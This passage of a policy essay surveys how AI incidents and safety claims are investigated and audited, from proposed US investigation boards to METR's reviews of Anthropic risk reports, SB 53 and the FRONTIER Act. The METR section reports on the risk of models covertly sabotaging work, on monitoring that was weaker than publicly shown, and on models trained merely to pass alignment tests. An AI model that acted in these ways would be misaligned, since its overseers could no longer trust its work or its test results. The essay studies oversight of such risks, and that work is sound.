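The incident also showed that the arrangement allows a conflict of interest. The institute was investigating an event that its own test had caused, and part of what needed explaining was its own decision to allow internet access. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict. A separate investigator could have questioned both the testers and Anthropic. The maintainer, who was neither Anthropic's customer nor a participant in the test, had the strongest interest in an independent account.

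### The proposed American investigation boards

A September 2026 proposal would create such an investigator in the United States, called the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board could subpoena evidence and publish reports, but not regulate. A bipartisan bill for a review board followed. Both remain proposals, and if the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

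Subpoenas would remove the main weakness of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had to rely on companies' goodwill. Evidence could still be delayed, because a company can refuse and make the agency ask a federal court to enforce the demand. But in United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Supreme Court set a test that agencies can meet fairly easily. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

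An investigator also needs to learn that something has happened. Everyone can see that an aircraft has crashed, but an AI developer may be the only one who knows that its model has helped someone break into a bank or has deceived its own engineers. Subpoena power does little for a board that does not know whom to question. A duty to report incidents, such as the one Japan is planning, would alert investigators to these cases.

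A statute could also keep a new board from ending as the Cyber Safety Review Board did, by giving its members fixed terms and requiring it to finish any investigation it announces.

An evaluator such as CAISI can test a model before anyone is hurt, but it may have to simulate the danger and guess how people will use the product. An investigation board would study real events after the damage. It might find that the developer had not caused the damage, for example because a customer had disabled the safeguards.

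### Who could challenge a report

The developer is the most likely claimant in each country. The table applies the courts' rules to a report that criticises a model but has no automatic consequences.

| Report | Where the developer would probably sue | Main obstacle | Change that would help the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | High Court in London | Judges block publication only for compelling reasons | Evidence that the institute ignored the developer's reply |
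| CAISI | Federal district court | The report is not final agency action | A law that bars federal agencies from buying a criticised model |
| Proposed US board | The court its statute names, or otherwise a federal district court | Lost sales are only a practical consequence, as in *Joshi* | A rule that makes another agency act on the board's findings |
| Japanese government, under Article 16 | District court | Publication is not normally a disposition | A binding order, as in the planned bill |

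DeepSeek could argue that the American evaluation was a sanction in disguise, citing Lutnick's remarks as evidence that officials wanted to damage the company. The argument would probably fail, as it did for the respirator makers. Political hostility might help DeepSeek show that officials intended to punish it, but would not show that the report was false or unauthorised. DeepSeek could more easily ask for a correction under federal information-quality guidelines if it found an error in the tests.

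In Chrysler v. Brown (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release information that the Trade Secrets Act protects. An American developer that shares secrets with an evaluator could use this ruling to keep a description of its training methods out of a report, even if it could not challenge the conclusion that its model was unsafe. The access agreement may add confidentiality promises. An evaluator should therefore settle before testing begins which kinds of information it may publish, and refuse terms that would let the company treat an embarrassing result as a trade secret.

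In Britain a developer would normally have three months to bring a claim. Its best argument would be that the institute had not let it answer a serious criticism. If the report warned of a present danger to the public, the judge would have a strong reason to allow publication while the case continued.

Japan's planned penalties would expose companies to punishment but also give them more access to the courts. At present, a developer that officials criticised under Article 16 would probably have to wait until the criticism harmed it and then sue for compensation, as the radish sprout growers did. Under the new law, a developer ordered to change its safeguards could ask a court to annul the order, because an order directly determines its legal duties. The judge could then examine the evidence behind the order, which no court is likely to do for a recommendation that the company is free to ignore.

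## Private evaluators, safety indices and AI companies' own reports

Universities, charities and campaign groups also test AI products and grade the companies that make them. They can publish without a minister's permission, but they have no legal right to see information a company wants to keep private. The clearest evidence on whether their publicity changes AI companies' behaviour comes from an audit of face-analysis software in 2017 and 2018, which predates today's models.

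### Face analysis, 2017 to 2020

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed people's gender from photographs. They used portraits of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. That December they sent the results to the companies, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii, without telling any of them who the others were. They published the names in February 2018.

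Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
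| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two named companies took about six months. Microsoft and IBM referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

The comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too, from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so neither was a random choice. Still, Amazon's and Kairos's error rates for darker-skinned women in 2018 were about as bad as those of the companies named in the first audit had been a year earlier. Kairos's case also suggests that a company can welcome an audit and still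 sell a product with the same fault.

Outside testing also provided a check on IBM's own figures. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The auditors measured 17%.

The improvement may have been limited to what the auditors measured. According to *Saving Face* (2020), a later paper on the ethics of such audits, Amazon's and Microsoft's products had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which both had already been publicly audited. A 2019 US government study tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Some of these produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces.

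In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Protests against police racism were the immediate cause, but shareholders, civil rights groups and a senator had already cited the audit's measurements in letters demanding action.

Like the Wisconsin hospital report, the audit compared competitors using a single test. The fault it found was also embarrassing, easy to explain and cheap to fix. Training on more varied photographs apparently accounted for much of the fix. Few complaints about today's frontier developers concern faults of this kind.

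### Two sets of grades

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, such as the sources of their training data and how people use their models. The index does not measure safety, so a company could get full marks even if the practices it disclosed were dangerous.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may have occurred because the researchers changed their questions and added companies that disclosed little. The 2024 rise is also hard to interpret, because the researchers began asking companies that year to submit their own transparency reports, and they found in 2025 that companies that do so score considerably higher.

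Six companies have appeared in all three editions. The two with the lowest scores in 2023 had risen by 2025, Amazon from 12 to 39 and AI21 Labs from 25 to 66. The two with the highest scores had fallen, Meta from 54 to 31 and OpenAI from 48 to 35. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

The researchers' own explanation is that the three most transparent companies in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, which may ask about training data before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers infer that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

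The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades safety more directly. Its staff collect public evidence and companies' survey answers, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies from A+ to F. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, used 37 indicators in six areas. On "existential safety", which covers preparations for AI that might escape human control, none of the nine companies scored above D+, and six failed.

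In the first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted as *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody". By December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had a C+. In July 2026 Anthropic still had a C+, OpenAI had dropped to a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

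OpenAI's slip below a C+ means little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's score as 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Newspapers print the letter grade, which small changes in a panel's opinions can alter.

Low-scoring companies have moved both up and down the rankings. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions of its index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta gained one of those places because xAI dropped below it. California's law on safety reporting also took effect between the two editions, which gave Meta a reason to improve apart from its ranking.

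The grades seem to have achieved nothing on the most expensive question, which is whether companies will pause development. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that pauses could lose its position in the market, which costs far more than new training photographs. Getting a C instead of a C+ is unlikely to outweigh that loss, particularly if most of the people at risk are not the company's customers.

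### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Companies can respond more easily to criticism that they have clearly left something out than to a grade. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual report on its safety tests. Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model. But it had promised in 2023 to publish a report with every significant new model, and in 2024 it had joined an international commitment in Seoul to be open about its testing.

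Researchers and journalists complained. On 16 April Google published a six-page model card, a summary of how the model worked and had performed, which critics called sparse. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitment. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework. The criticism may have helped, but California had enacted a law two months earlier that would soon require such reports, so Google would have had to improve its procedures anyway.

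### METR's access to Anthropic

Outsiders can easily spot a missing document, but to judge whether a safety report is right, an evaluator usually needs to see what the company left out of it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has gone furthest in getting companies to agree to share that information.

METR's reviews have at least changed what Anthropic writes. In early 2026, METR (2026) read an unredacted Anthropic report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or Anthropic's work. Anthropic then sent a revised version, which METR also reviewed, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. In May, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that another report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research was very low. METR again expected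 changes to the public text. These revisions are a modest result, since a company can improve its argument without making its models safer.

The October 2026 review is more revealing. Anthropic had argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed little danger. It claimed that its models were unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit any damage.

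Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on alignment training or safeguards. That reason is less reassuring because the models' abilities are growing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

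Under the terms of that review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions. But METR worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had cut from the public one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have viewed the monitoring too favourably, and could not have discovered this without METR.

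Two weeks later METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. After seeing internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

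Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason deserves to be taken seriously, but it also means that the evidence most relevant to this particular danger is the evidence an AI company is least likely to release.

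Redactions hurt readers most where the evidence is ambiguous. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In a companion piece, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Other researchers cannot check the same data to see who is right, so they have to decide how much to trust METR.

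Redaction can do less harm if the evaluator says whether the missing information matters to its conclusions, which it can do without revealing secrets. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving METR more access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute the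 redactions without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies also choose their reviewers.

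### What a private publisher risks in court

A charity that publishes a damaging report lacks the protection from libel claims that a US agency has. The First Amendment gives it a good chance of winning if it is sued, but does not spare it the cost of defending itself.

In 1970 the magazine Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge found that the sound had moved only along the wall between the speakers, and ruled for the company. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled against Bose because the company had not shown that the magazine knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A prominent AI company would probably have to meet the same standard. But defending such a lawsuit can take years. Suzuki sued the magazine's owner in 1996 over a test that suggested one of its cars rolled over easily, and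 the case did not settle until 2004.

Publishing a grade carries less legal risk than publishing a measurement. In 2010 a federal judge in California dismissed a software company's complaint about its low position in an industry ranking, because the ranking was an opinion and could not be proved false. A C+ for governance is probably an opinion too. A statement that a model complied with 94% of malicious requests is a factual claim, so an evaluator should keep the test records to support it.

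English law is harder on publishers. If a company shows that a factual statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to, the publishers generally have to prove that the statement was true or show that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Since 2013, peer-reviewed articles in academic journals have had special protection unless the author acted with malice, which is a reason to publish an audit in a journal before putting it on a website.

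Confidentiality agreements are a greater legal danger than libel to an evaluator like METR. Truth is a defence to libel but not to breach of contract, and a company may find it easier to get an injunction to protect a trade secret than to stop a libel. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that the First Amendment did not excuse a newspaper from its promise of confidentiality to a source. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing. This protects METR from leaks and lawsuits but leaves few colleagues able to check the work.

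An evaluator without an agreement has to use the public product and accept its terms of service. AI companies commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which a safety tester may need to do, and they can suspend the tester's account. In March 2024 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. The auditors of the face-analysis products limited this risk by using the software as any paying developer would.

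Breaking a website's terms is not usually a crime in the United States. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that researchers who planned to create fake accounts to look for discrimination would not break the main computer-crime law. But a company can still sue for breach of contract. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech there, over how it had collected its data. X blamed the group for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising but did not claim libel. The judge dismissed the case in 2024 under a California law against suits meant to silence critics, and wrote that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. A small charity in a state without such a law might have given in long before a ruling.

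### California's law

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is the first American statute to make frontier developers publish accounts of how they handle catastrophic risk. It has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. It must also publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

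Under this law, Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro could have been expensive, unless the main purpose of the "experimental" release was to develop or evaluate the model. The law does not count such releases.

California's law makes companies keep the promises in their own frameworks but does not specify how safe a model must be, so the wording of those promises matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for models with high cyberattack ability. OpenAI said it had complied, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The state does not appear to have announced a penalty against any developer under the law.

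A company can avoid such disputes by promising less. Nathan Calvin, who works for an AI safety advocacy group, has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this as necessary for flexibility in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when doing so was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version. When published promises become enforceable, even a company that supports the law has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in a different document.

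SB 53 also does not require an outside audit. Unless a whistleblower comes forward or something goes wrong, the attorney general may have little evidence of whether a company followed its framework except the company's own account.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would fill that gap. The 22 July text of Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose duties like California's and add an annual audit of whether a large developer followed its own framework. The auditor and the developer could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

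The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organisation". It would judge whether the framework itself was good enough and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold or soften a bad one. Officials would get the unredacted version on request.

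Under the bill, the developer could still redact trade secrets, security details and some other material from the public copy, but only as far as reasonably necessary, and it would have to describe what it had removed and why. If a federal or state attorney general thought it had removed too much, a Commerce Department official would have to review the redaction within 30 days. METR, by contrast, can dispute a redaction only in public.

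The risk of losing its licence would also give a verifier a reason to put criticism in writing, even though the developer pays its fees. If a model turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, the verifier that had assessed it could lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The bill protects verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, but it does not clearly protect them from a developer that sues over a critical report.

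The standard is the weak point because a verifier would have to decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but whether better medicines outweigh a small chance of a pandemic is a political question, and nobody knows how to measure that chance.

The bill would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would not create a publication-only regulator.

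### The accord's auditors and the case for confidentiality

The White House chose a lighter arrangement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

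The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish. None of the deadlines requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so the board is the intended audience.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Text of July 2026 | Voluntary pledge |
| Outside check | None required | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
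| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus redacted audit reports | No deadline for publishing findings |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | None |

The case for confidential audits is reasonable. Employees may speak more freely to someone who will not quote them. An auditor can describe a security hole in full without helping an attacker. A board can also order the company to delay a release, which no outside publisher can do. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It argues that evaluators with deep access can give the public reasoned conclusions instead.

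That last argument supports publishing the conclusions rather than reporting them only to the board. Directors answer to shareholders, who in the share-price studies reacted to little beyond the legal costs when a company harmed strangers. In the Wisconsin experiment, hospitals also improved less when their results were private than when they were public, though an AI company's board may respond differently from hospital managers.

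Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, makes a different case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra points out that financial auditors apply settled rules, while nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to pass them. An AI auditor therefore has to decide what would count as evidence for a claim before verifying it. If auditors do this in private, other researchers cannot find their mistakes or build better standards on their work. On this view, secrecy does more harm now than it will once the methods are mature.

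Cotra's argument is persuasive for methods and ordinary results, but less so for a working recipe for an attack or for faster AI research. An auditor could withhold such recipes and still publish its conclusions, the limits on its access and a description of what the company removed, as METR does. The six companies could adopt that practice for their new auditors without waiting for Congress. They could begin by announcing which auditors they have hired, what those auditors may examine and whether they are free to publish.
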